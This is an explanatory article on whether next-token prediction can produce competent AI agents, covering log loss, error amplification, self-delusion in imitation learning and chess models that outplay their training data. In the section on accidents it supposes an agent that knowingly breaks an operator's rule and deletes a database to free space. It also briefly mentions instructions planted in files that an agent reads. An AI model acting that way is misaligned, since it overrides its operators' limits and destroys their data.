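# Can next-token prediction alone produce a competent agent, and can its errors do real harm?

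## What do "next-token prediction alone" and "agentic competence" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict each next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Companies now connect these models to other software, so that a model's output can run a command, change a file or send a payment. Researchers disagree about whether training in prediction alone can produce a system that handles long tasks well. Predictions can also be wrong, and when software acts on a wrong one, the mistake can do real harm. Both issues depend on terms that people use loosely, especially "prediction" and "agent".

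### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In next-token prediction, the model uses all the tokens of a text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an administrator's notes contain the words "clear out the temporary files" followed by `rm -r`, the start of a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that deletes a folder and everything in it. A model might assign a probability of 0.70 to the next token being `tmp`, the folder of temporary files, 0.05 to `src`, the folder where programmers usually keep source code, and the remaining 0.25 to all other tokens combined.

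During training, the next token is already known because the text has already been written. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the notes went on with `tmp`, the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. If they went on with `src`, it is −ln 0.05 = 3.00. A probability of 1 for the right token gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. An automatic procedure then changes the network's numbers slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to more text. Over many texts, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. The loss doesn't depend on the consequences of an error, so the name of a folder to delete and a comma add the same loss if the model gave them the same probability.

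Although the model predicts one token at a time, the losses add up to a judgement on the whole text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the probability of a sequence of tokens a₁ to aₙ after a prompt x as a product:

P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short command have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the whole command has probability 0.504. The three losses, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, sum to 0.69, which is −ln 0.504. Lowering the loss on single tokens is therefore the same as raising the probability of the complete texts in the training data.

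In autoregressive generation, a program picks a token from the model's prediction, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the administrator's command will end in `src` about one time in twenty. The model can also produce a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement presented as fact.

In training, the tokens that precede each prediction come from existing text, but when the model writes, more and more of them are its own. Small inaccuracies can then compound as the output gets longer, which Rohatgi and colleagues call error amplification. The same problem occurs in behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. A car that learned to steer this way may drift slowly off the road. Next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, with the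 writer of the training text as the expert and each token as an action.

### The stages of training

The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, which is next-token prediction on a broad collection of text and produces a base model. Many developers then add mid-training, which uses data meant to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics, coding and handling long texts. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places this stage between pre-training and the later stages. In the broad sense, post-training means all training after the base model. Specialists often use the word only for the last stages, which *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) divides into supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

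Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on examples chosen for the model to imitate. Developers collect good answers, or records of well-executed tasks, and train the model to predict them, normally with the same log loss as before.

Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own attempts at a task. Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails its tests. The model makes sixteen attempts, a checking program runs the tests after each one, and three attempts pass. Training then makes the tokens in those three attempts more likely and the tokens in the failed attempts less likely. Nobody needs to have written a correct repair beforehand, and there is no recorded next token to compare with. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu and Qian, 2025) surveys this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and an older one in which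 the score comes from human preferences.

The network still outputs a probability for every token afterwards, but these probabilities no longer estimate how often a token follows in any body of text. They reflect what the model learned in pre-training, altered by further training that favored high-scoring outputs. The names of the stages don't always show which training method is used, since Liu and Qian include pre-training among the phases in which developers apply reinforcement learning, and *Reinforcement Mid-Training* proposes it for the middle stage.

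Improvements in capability come increasingly from these later stages, known as post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment.

### Two chess programs

Garrin McGoldrick, whom Stephen Downes quotes on his website, explains the difference with two imaginary chess systems. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and learned partly from games it generated itself. Both take in a position and output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

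Chess programs usually look for the best move, but some predict the move a human will play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced a program of the second kind, Maia, a network trained on games between people on the website Lichess. Maia has nine versions, one for each band of player ratings between 1100 and 1900, and each version predicted best near the band it was trained on. Where a human blundered, a version that found the better move would have made a wrong prediction.

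AlphaZero is the real counterpart of the system that plays to win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program was given only the rules, started from random play and trained by playing against itself. After four hours of training it outperformed Stockfish, then a world-champion program, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

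The contrast is less clean than it looks, because part of AlphaZero's training is itself a kind of prediction. Before each move the program searches through possible continuations, and the search yields a preference π over the available moves. When the game ends, its result z is −1, 0 or +1. The network outputs its own move probabilities p and an expected result v, and training minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

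The last term only keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term is log loss, averaged over the moves that the search preferred. So AlphaZero learns to predict moves, but its own search selected those moves to try to win the game.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design both to predict human moves and to play to win, and trained it on recorded games in both cases. With games between people, the largest version matched 57.1% of human moves. With games that a chess engine had played against itself, the design added over 100 points to the engine's strength on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. One has to know where the target moves came from, and whether winning had any part in selecting them, to tell a predictor of people from a player trained to win. The form of the output and the network design don't distinguish the two, and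 the loss formula may not either.

Language models have the same complication. Suppose developers train a model with log loss on transcripts from another model that had undergone reinforcement learning. The new model's own training is pure prediction, but trial and error shaped the behaviour it imitates.

### What "alone" can refer to

In the phrase "next-token prediction alone", the last word can refer to a system's output, to its training or to the software around it.

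When "next-token prediction alone" describes a system's output, it means that the system emits one token at a time and nothing else. This is true of nearly all language models in use (diffusion models, which are less common, do not write in sequence). This definition does little to settle whether a system can be a competent agent, since both chess programs also emit one move at a time.

As a description of training, "next-token prediction alone" means that only log loss on text shaped the model. A base model in the strict sense meets this condition. So does the small chess player in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), which learned solely by predicting the next character of game records and still beat the lowest level of Stockfish in most games. The dispute is over whether this kind of training can produce a competent agent. Today's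 leading agents cannot settle it, because their developers also used reinforcement learning, so neither their successes nor their failures prove whether prediction alone is enough. How a trained network works internally is a separate question. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the task that shaped a system does not describe how the system works.

As a description of software, "next-token prediction alone" means that the model runs without a scaffold, the ordinary program that runs the model's loop, holds its memory and carries out its commands. In that sense, the answer is trivially no, because a model with nothing attached to it only produces text, which can't free disk space or pay bills by itself. Any serious version of the question is therefore about how much of the competence comes from the model when it runs with a scaffold.

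### From a goal to a command and back

The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from readers. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* gives a similar definition and distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines what happens next, from workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of the steps.

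Suppose a model has to free 20 gigabytes on a server's nearly full disk without losing any records. The scaffold puts this goal and a description of the available tools into the model's text. The model then writes a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that a program can execute. The call names the shell as the tool and `df -h` as the command, which lists the disks and their free space. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command and adds the result to the text. The main disk is 98% full, and a second disk is almost empty. Given this result, the model writes another command, which finds 31 gigabytes of old log files. Its next command, to compress them, fails with the message "No space left on device", because the compressed copies need space before the originals can be deleted. The model then writes a command that moves the logs to the second disk and compresses them there.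 After a last check shows enough free space, the model writes a closing message without a tool call, and the loop stops.

Agentic competence is the ability to reach a goal over many steps, using feedback and recovering from mistakes. A model that repeated the failed compression, or reported success without checking the disk again, would lack this competence even if each of its commands were correctly formed. A task's horizon is its length, measured either in steps (here about half a dozen) or in the time a skilled person would need (perhaps 15 minutes).

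Unlike a book or a web page, the text in this loop mixes reports from the world with the model's own choices. If an administrator's log contains a command to restore last night's backup, a reader can infer that a backup probably exists, since the administrator would have known. The model can't infer this from a command it chose itself. A predictor that treats its own action as evidence about the world in this way makes an error called self-delusion.

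The scaffold can make a large difference to the result. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which locate a file starting from the current folder, once the agent had moved to another folder. Without retraining the model, the engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and by their account the model then used it without error. In the same guide, Anthropic warns that autonomy brings higher costs and a risk of compounding errors. The programmer Solomon Hykes described the danger in a mock definition, "An AI agent is an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop," which Willison (2025) quoted with approval.

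### Accidents

An accident is harm that nobody intended and no attacker caused. If the agent on the server deletes the customer database because the model misidentified the database folder as a folder of old logs, that is an accident. It is still an accident if the operator carelessly gave the agent far wider permissions than the job needed, because the operator did not intend the harm.

The same command can have other causes. An employee with a grudge may have told the agent to destroy the data, which is misuse. An outsider may have planted an instruction in a file the agent would read, which is an attack. Or the operator may have forbidden any change to the database, and the model may have written that it was aware of the rule, then deleted the data anyway as the quickest way to free space. In that case the model knowingly exceeded its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*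 (2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions, and among malfunctions it distinguishes reliability challenges from loss of control. Accidents belong mostly under reliability.

Accidents and knowing breaches are the hardest to distinguish. A model may break a rule because the rule appeared thousands of tokens earlier and had little effect on the prediction, or because the model interpreted the rule as covering something else. The damage is the same in each case, so investigators need the full log of the run, including anything the model wrote before the command, to tell the cases apart. Even then, the model's written reason may not match the computation that produced the action.

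## Would a perfect predictor of text act competently?

The case for prediction alone is easiest to judge in an idealised form, for a model whose predictions are as good as predictions can be. The argument that such a model would also act competently has four premises:

1. Text records competent action.
2. A model can reach a very low log loss only by modelling the process that produced the text.
3. Sampling from near-perfect predictions reproduces that process.
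4. A prompt can select a competent author from among all the authors in the training data.

If all four hold, someone with a broken server can write the opening of an expert's repair log, and the model will continue the log as the expert would have. A scaffold can then run the commands the model writes.

Text records some competent action. Administrators post command logs, programmers publish their changes along with the test results, and chess websites store games move by move. But a repair guide usually gives the commands that worked and omits the wrong guesses that came before them. A model would have to learn how to recover from wrong guesses by training on less edited text, such as bug reports and chat logs.

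### What a low loss requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in March 2023 that good prediction requires a model of the world behind the text. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that a network which compresses the statistics of text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text" (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Better prediction allows better compression because a text takes fewer bits to store when a model gives its tokens high probabilities. He also said that text is a projection of the world (also reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener*). Later that month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He held that a network could use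 next-token prediction to deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead people to write what they do.

For example, suppose a server log records a 500-gigabyte disk with 490 gigabytes in use, then a command that moves 31 gigabytes elsewhere, then a second check of the disk. The second check will show 459 gigabytes in use, or 92%. A model that gave equal probability to each of a hundred percentages would have a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, when predicting that percentage. A model that kept track of the disk and did the subtraction would have a loss near 0. Training therefore favours changes to the network that bring it closer to tracking the disk.

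Only a perfect predictor must have all of these skills, and no real model is perfect. Training favours a skill more strongly when more tokens require it. If one token in 10,000 calls for this kind of bookkeeping, a model that fails at it every time adds only 0.00046 to its average loss. So a model can come very close to the lowest possible loss and still lack a skill that matters a great deal to an agent.

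Sutskever told Patel that the approach of predicting text would go very far, but that it was probably not quite the form that human-level AI would take. When Patel asked why language models might turn out to have created little economic value by 2030, Sutskever pointed to a lack of reliability.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Under certain conditions, sampling from a perfect predictor provably reproduces the process behind the text. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model whose next-token probabilities are always exactly right also assigns the right probability to every whole text. Sampling from the model therefore produces each continuation of an opening exactly as often as the original authors would have written it.

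For a model that is only nearly right, one needs to know how much worse its texts can be. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the gap between model and expert with the Hellinger distance, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Let p(t) be the probability that the expert writes the text t, and q(t) the probability that the model does. The distance D is defined by

D² = Σ (√p(t) − √q(t))²

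where the sum runs over all possible texts. D is 0 if the two probabilities agree for every text, and √2 if the expert and the model have no possible text in common. Now give every text a quality score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. Then

model's average score ≥ expert's average score − D

The difference between the average scores is the sum, over all texts, of the score times p − q. This sum is largest when the score is 1 for every text that the expert writes more often than the model does, and 0 for every other text. The difference is therefore at most the sum of p − q over the texts where p is larger. Since p and q each add up to 1, that bound is half the sum of |p − q| over all texts.

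The second step bounds this total in terms of D. Each |p − q| equals |√p − √q| times (√p + √q). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, the total is at most D times the square root of Σ(√p + √q)². Each term of this sum is at most 2(p + q), so the sum is at most 4 and its square root is at most 2. The total is therefore at most 2D, and half of it is at most D.

If an expert's programs pass their tests 90% of the time and D is 0.05, the model's programs pass at least 85% of the time. The same guarantee holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating of a proof's correctness or an essay's coherence.

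A distance of 0.05 is a demanding standard, however. D² is never larger than the model's excess loss on a whole text, which is its average loss minus that of a perfect predictor. An excess of 0.0025 therefore guarantees a distance of at most 0.05, but over a text of 1,000 tokens that averages only 0.0000025 per token.

Rohatgi and colleagues take from earlier work by Foster and colleagues a condition under which training gets this close. Suppose training can choose among N candidate models, one of which matches the expert exactly, and it picks the candidate with the lowest loss on n example texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

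D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

With a million candidates and 99% confidence, about 14,700 texts bring D down to 0.05. The formula does not depend on the length of the texts. A real network can take far more than a million forms. Similar bounds exist for infinite sets of candidates, but they require more text as the set becomes more flexible.

These results depend on conditions that often don't hold in practice. The model must receive the same mix of prompts as the expert did, and the score must depend only on the prompt and the text. The argument can fail if the expert knew something the model cannot see. One of the candidate models must also match the expert, which is hard for a network of limited size that has to represent all the text on the internet. Without such a candidate, the model's shortfall can grow with the length of the text. The word "expert" is also misleading, because in these formulas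 it means whoever wrote the training text, skilled or not.

### Experts, amateurs and prompts

Suppose that 30% of the people who post server repairs online are experts, whose repairs work 90% of the time, and 70% are amateurs, whose repairs work 40% of the time. After a neutral prompt, a perfect predictor writes like an amateur 70% of the time, so its repairs work only 55% of the time. Its predictions are still perfect, because the amateurs' mistakes are part of the text, and a model that left them out would have a higher loss.

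A prompt can change the mix of experts and amateurs. Suppose the post opens with a precise description of the fault and the software versions, and experts are nine times as likely as amateurs to open this way. The odds of an expert to an amateur rise from 3:7 to 27:7, so the expert share rises to 79%, and the repairs work about 80% of the time.

The model's own output shifts the odds as well. If its first command contains a mistake that amateurs make five times as often as experts, the odds fall to 27 to 35, an expert share of 44%. From then on, a perfect predictor is more likely to continue like an amateur than like an expert, because amateurs wrote most of the texts that began this way.

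So a prompt helps only if it contains something that goes along with competence in the training data. The opening "I am an expert" would be of little use if amateurs wrote it just as often. The subject of a text can do part of this work, since people tend to write about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition for the case of two authors, a and b. A model trained on both can outscore each of them only if, averaged over the test questions,

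(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Here r is an author's expected score on a question, and g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that author. Authors who write more about a subject must tend to be better at it.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each score 0.9 in their own field and 0.3 in the other's, so each averages 0.6 on a test split equally between the two fields. If each wrote 80% of the texts in their own field and the other 20% in the other's, a perfect predictor of those texts scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 in both fields. It beats both authors overall but still does worse than the lawyer in law. If each had written half the texts in each field, the predictor would average 0.6, the same as they do.

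Abreu and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using fictional people and places so that the model couldn't know any of the facts beforehand. Each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and had wrong beliefs about the rest. The model could still reach high accuracy if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. The experiment shows that selection by subject can work, but the texts were simple template sentences, so it doesn't show how reliably a prompt picks out competent authors from ordinary web text.

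*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model trained by prediction to the laws of physics, and the prompt to an opening scene. The laws determine how the scene develops, whether it contains people with goals or only rocks. A character in the resulting text may pursue a goal with great skill, while another prompt to the same model produces a character with a different goal, or a table of rainfall figures. In this picture, a base model isn't an agent, although it can produce one. The agent lasts only as long as the text makes it likely to. Many people who post about a broken server give up halfway, and the characters a perfect predictor produced would give up about as often.

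### Whether predicting is harder than writing

If a model can at best write like the expert that its prompt selects, human skill looks like a ceiling. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that it is no such thing, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.)

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote an entry such as "8633, 89, 97" chose two primes and multiplied them. A predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it, which is much harder, and no practical method can do this on ordinary computers when the primes are very large. A predictor faces the same problem on a page that lists hashes, each followed by its source text. A hash is a short code that a computer can easily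 calculate from a text but cannot feasibly turn back into that text.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. Researchers can report a result by looking at their data, but a model predicting their report has to work out how the experiment came out. People may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky argued that a model can predict human errors without being equally prone to them, and compared it to an actress who knows a person well enough to play the mistakes that person would make. He concluded that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human".

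Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that models need not stop at the human level, but argued that Yudkowsky's step about the harder task was invalid. Brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will register. Perfectly predicting the signals from a person's retina would be as limitless a task as perfectly predicting the web, since people also look at data from particle colliders. Comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires setting a level of performance for each. At realistic levels neither is clearly harder, because people can't predict web text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 can't do what a person does. Kulveit also objected that a training goal reveals little about what a system will learn, since people can try hard to predict lottery numbers for the prize without becoming able to do it.

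Yudkowsky replied that he had meant something narrower, that being human isn't enough to solve the training task. He was answering people who believe that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than humans. Kulveit agreed that this belief was wrong but still considered the step invalid. In a later round of comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, defenders of the essay took it to mean that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, as it would in chess or in calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. With that meaning, the essay rebuts one argument that human ability is a ceiling for these models. Kulveit's point about lottery numbers still holds, because a reward for superhuman prediction doesn't show that any real network will achieve it. One reviewer thought that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers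 had stopped relying on predicting human text alone.

Kulveit also discussed where a model's skill comes from. A network might find a clever method by itself because it helps with prediction, or it might learn the method from texts in which people use it. He expected a mixture of the two in models like GPT-4. The distinction matters for the supposed ceiling because people already have the methods that a model copies from them.

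Another discussion below the essay used hashes to show how log loss can fail to reproduce the process behind a text. The example was pages that give a hash and then the phrase it came from. The writer chose the phrase, calculated its hash and wrote the two down in reverse order. A program built to produce realistic pages could do the same, and its pairs would always match. A model trained with log loss has no practical way to do this, so it writes random characters that look like a hash, followed by an unrelated phrase. Such pages are rare, so the failure hardly affects the average loss, but on them the Hellinger distance between writer and model is close to its maximum.

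The hash example also bears on whether predictors should be called "simulators". Yudkowsky's essay rejects the word, and janus replied that a predictor becomes a simulator as soon as one samples from it repeatedly. Repeated sampling can produce a hash page that resembles the original, but it doesn't simulate how the author made the page.

### Chess models that outplayed their data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model trained only by prediction can beat the people it learned from. They start with a negative result. Suppose each author is equally likely to have written any given training example. A perfect predictor's output is then an average of all the authors, and an average cannot score higher than the best of them. (The lawyer and the cryptographer escape this result because each wrote more about one field.)

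A setting called temperature gets around this problem by changing how a program picks tokens from the model's prediction. At a temperature of 1, the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks the most probable token almost every time. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split among ten blunders, with 6% choosing each. At a temperature of 1, the model blunders 60% of the time. Near 0, it almost always plays the best move, because that is the most common one.

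Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The 50-million-parameter models learned to predict game records character by character, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

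At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. For the weakest model, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but the gain was far larger in a few positions. This fits the idea that a vote mainly removes occasional serious blunders.

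The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because stronger players' choices varied less in the positions the researchers could compare. A vote helps only when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model at low temperature makes it every time.

Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with their fictional facts. When each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. They note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case the majority answer is wrong.

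These gains come from departing from the predicted probabilities, so they don't support the claim that faithful sampling is enough. They show that training on prediction can give a model more skill than any of its sources had, and that a simple change in how a program picks tokens can bring it out. But Zhang and colleagues describe the extra skill in chess as the removal of errors, and say they have no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have found.

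To go further, a model would have to combine what different people know. Abreu and colleagues describe questions that no single expert can answer because each requires two facts known to different experts. A model could answer them if it learned the general rule for joining facts, which may be simpler than memorising every combination. In his first interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested more boldly that one could ask a sufficiently capable network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the network might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data, though he added that this would not work indefinitely.

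All of this depends on how well models generalise, and Sutskever later sounded less confident about that. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. An agent on a long task needs such an estimate to abandon a failing approach early. Sutskever thought pre-training might provide one but did not find this obvious.

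## Is predicting an expert's next action the same as acting well?

A model can predict an expert perfectly and still wrongly predict what happens when it acts in the expert's place. The guarantee in the previous section covers texts that the model writes from start to finish, but an agent writes only its actions, and the results come from its environment. If the expert chose actions using knowledge that the model lacks, the model's predictions of the results can be badly wrong, no matter how much text it learned from.

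### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, reduces the problem to two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement has a probability of 1/2. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The training records list only the box the expert opened and what was in it. Half read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize", so no record contains a frog.

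A model that predicts these records perfectly gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being the expert's choice. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with probability 1 that the box contains the prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

When the model chooses a box itself, it samples from its own predictions without any information about where the prize is, so its true chance of winning is 1/2. But if it picks box 1, its text now reads "box 1", just as the records do, and it again gives the prize a probability of 1. It would do the same after picking box 2. Half the time the box contains a frog, which the model had given a probability of 0. This is self-delusion, since the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

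If the model also wrote the outcomes, it would write "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" equally often, as in the records, so its mistake would show only when someone opened a real box.

### Conditioning and intervention

The error comes from a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Here the confounder is the prize's position, θ, which determines which box a the expert opens and what that box contains.

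Conditioning means updating probabilities on the fact that something happened. It gives information about the causes of an event as well as its effects. If the model conditions on the choice of box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The calculation multiplies the halves by 1 and 0, the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. These probabilities are correct for the expert but wrong for the model, which was equally likely to open box 1 in either case.

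An intervention sets something from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing its needle down isn't. The notation do(a) marks an action as an intervention. The probability of opening box 1 is then the same number q wherever the prize is, and q cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

The chance of a prize follows from this:

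P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Calculating this requires knowing what causes what, which the records don't show. Suppose a host waited for the player's choice and then put the prize in that box. The records would look identical, but any choice would then guarantee a prize. More records of the same kind can't show which situation the model is in.

### When feedback does not correct the mistake

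Ortega and colleagues tested whether a few bad results would correct the delusion, using a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. This loss is three times as likely if arm 3 isn't the best arm, but an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. If the model treats its own pull as an expert's, the odds of arm 3 against each other arm double, and the model's probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to 8%.

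Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each model, in which arm 1 was best. The model that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and never tried arm 1. The model that treated its actions as interventions tried several arms and came to favour arm 1 in all three runs.

The delusion can last much longer than 20 pulls. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar five-armed game for 2,000 steps. In some settings, the imitator repeated its first random choice throughout, so it had the right arm in only one game out of five. In others, it matched the expert. A slight change in how noisy the feedback was could determine which happened. Imitation worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because each choice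 then counted as weaker evidence about which arm was right. The paper also cites earlier reports of driving systems that learned by imitation and repeated their last steering or braking action.

### An invented file name

In a conversation, a language model's words are its actions, and the user's words are its observations. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model will mistake its own actions for evidence about the world if it doesn't distinguish the two. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author, because people who named authors in the training data often had information that the model lacks.

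Agents make a similar mistake with identifiers. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of language models that operate business software, has an error category for IDs, names, timestamps and web addresses that an agent states as fact with no basis in the user's request or the log of the run. These errors are consistent with self-delusion, but that connection is an interpretation that *Agent-Diff* doesn't make.

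For example, an agent restoring a damaged database might write the path of a backup file without first listing the folder. In administrators' logs, a path like this might name a real file 98% of the time, because the administrator had looked. The agent's guess might be right 5% of the time. A model that conditions on its own guess would still give the file a 98% chance of existing, and would rarely check for it before deleting the damaged copy. Self-delusion would explain why the model relies on the path, but not why it invented the path.

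If the agent lists the folder first, the difficulty goes away because the path comes from the tool's output. Ortega and colleagues give this as the main limit of their result. Conditioning and intervention give the same answer when the observations reveal what the expert knew, so they expect little effect in many practical domains. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, states more exactly that the problem arises only if unrecorded information influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. If the administrator didn't know which backups were corrupt either, the choice of file carries no hidden information about that.

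### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two training signals, both log loss. In factual teaching, the model predicts the result of its own action, and the penalty depends on what happens. In counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's action but carries out one it sampled itself. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then names the action he would have taken, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave that action.

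Suppose the box game allows a second try. The model opens box 1 and finds a frog, and the expert names box 2. Over many games, the model learns to assign a probability of 1/2 to finding the prize on the first try, and to switch boxes after finding a frog. It could not have learned to switch from the original records, because the expert never found a frog.

So the remedy still trains the model by next-token prediction, but it needs data beyond recordings. If the model picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording may begin with the model's action, but the hidden facts may have been different in that case. Ortega and colleagues call learning an adaptive agent from recordings alone an open problem, and more recordings don't solve it.

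Douglas and colleagues tried a version that needs no expert during the second stage. They first trained a small network on games in which experts opened a 15-switch padlock. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game, while the other five had random ones that only the experts knew. After this training, the model predicted that the lock would open once it had set the five random switches, although it had only guessed their positions. The researchers measured the gap between this prediction and the true probability with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on the model's own games, with the failures marked. But this training didn't supply the five random positions, so the share of games in which the model found the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

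Correct expectations don't guarantee good actions either. If players in the box game could pay a small fee to look inside a box first, the expert would never need to. A model that learned to match the expert's choices wouldn't look either, so it would win only half the time. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes the general problem, in which a student that imitates a better-informed teacher learns the average of what the teacher does across all the situations the student can't tell apart. Its remedy combines imitation with reinforcement learning and gives imitation more weight where the student can work out the teacher's action from what it sees. An agent on a server faces the same problem if it learns from administrators who remembered where their files were and never listed the folder.

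This problem has returned in recent methods for training language models to reason. In on-policy self-distillation, a model attempts a problem, and a copy of the same model that also has the solution acts as its teacher and scores each token. Robert and Qader (2026) review this work for mathematics in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. A teacher that has the answer assigns lower probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to skip deliberation that it still needs. They report relative losses of up to 17% in models trained to reason at length. This harm occurs even though the student trains on its own attempts. By their rule, a teacher's extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when the student is used. For example, a car with only a camera can learn from a driving program that was given the exact layout of the scene, because the camera image shows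 most of that layout.

### Asking for a good result

Another way to get competent actions from a predictor is to label each record with its result and then request a good result. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from records of situations, actions and rewards. The user specifies the total reward wanted, and the model predicts the next action in a record with that total. Starting a prompt with "The following repair worked" is a similar request.

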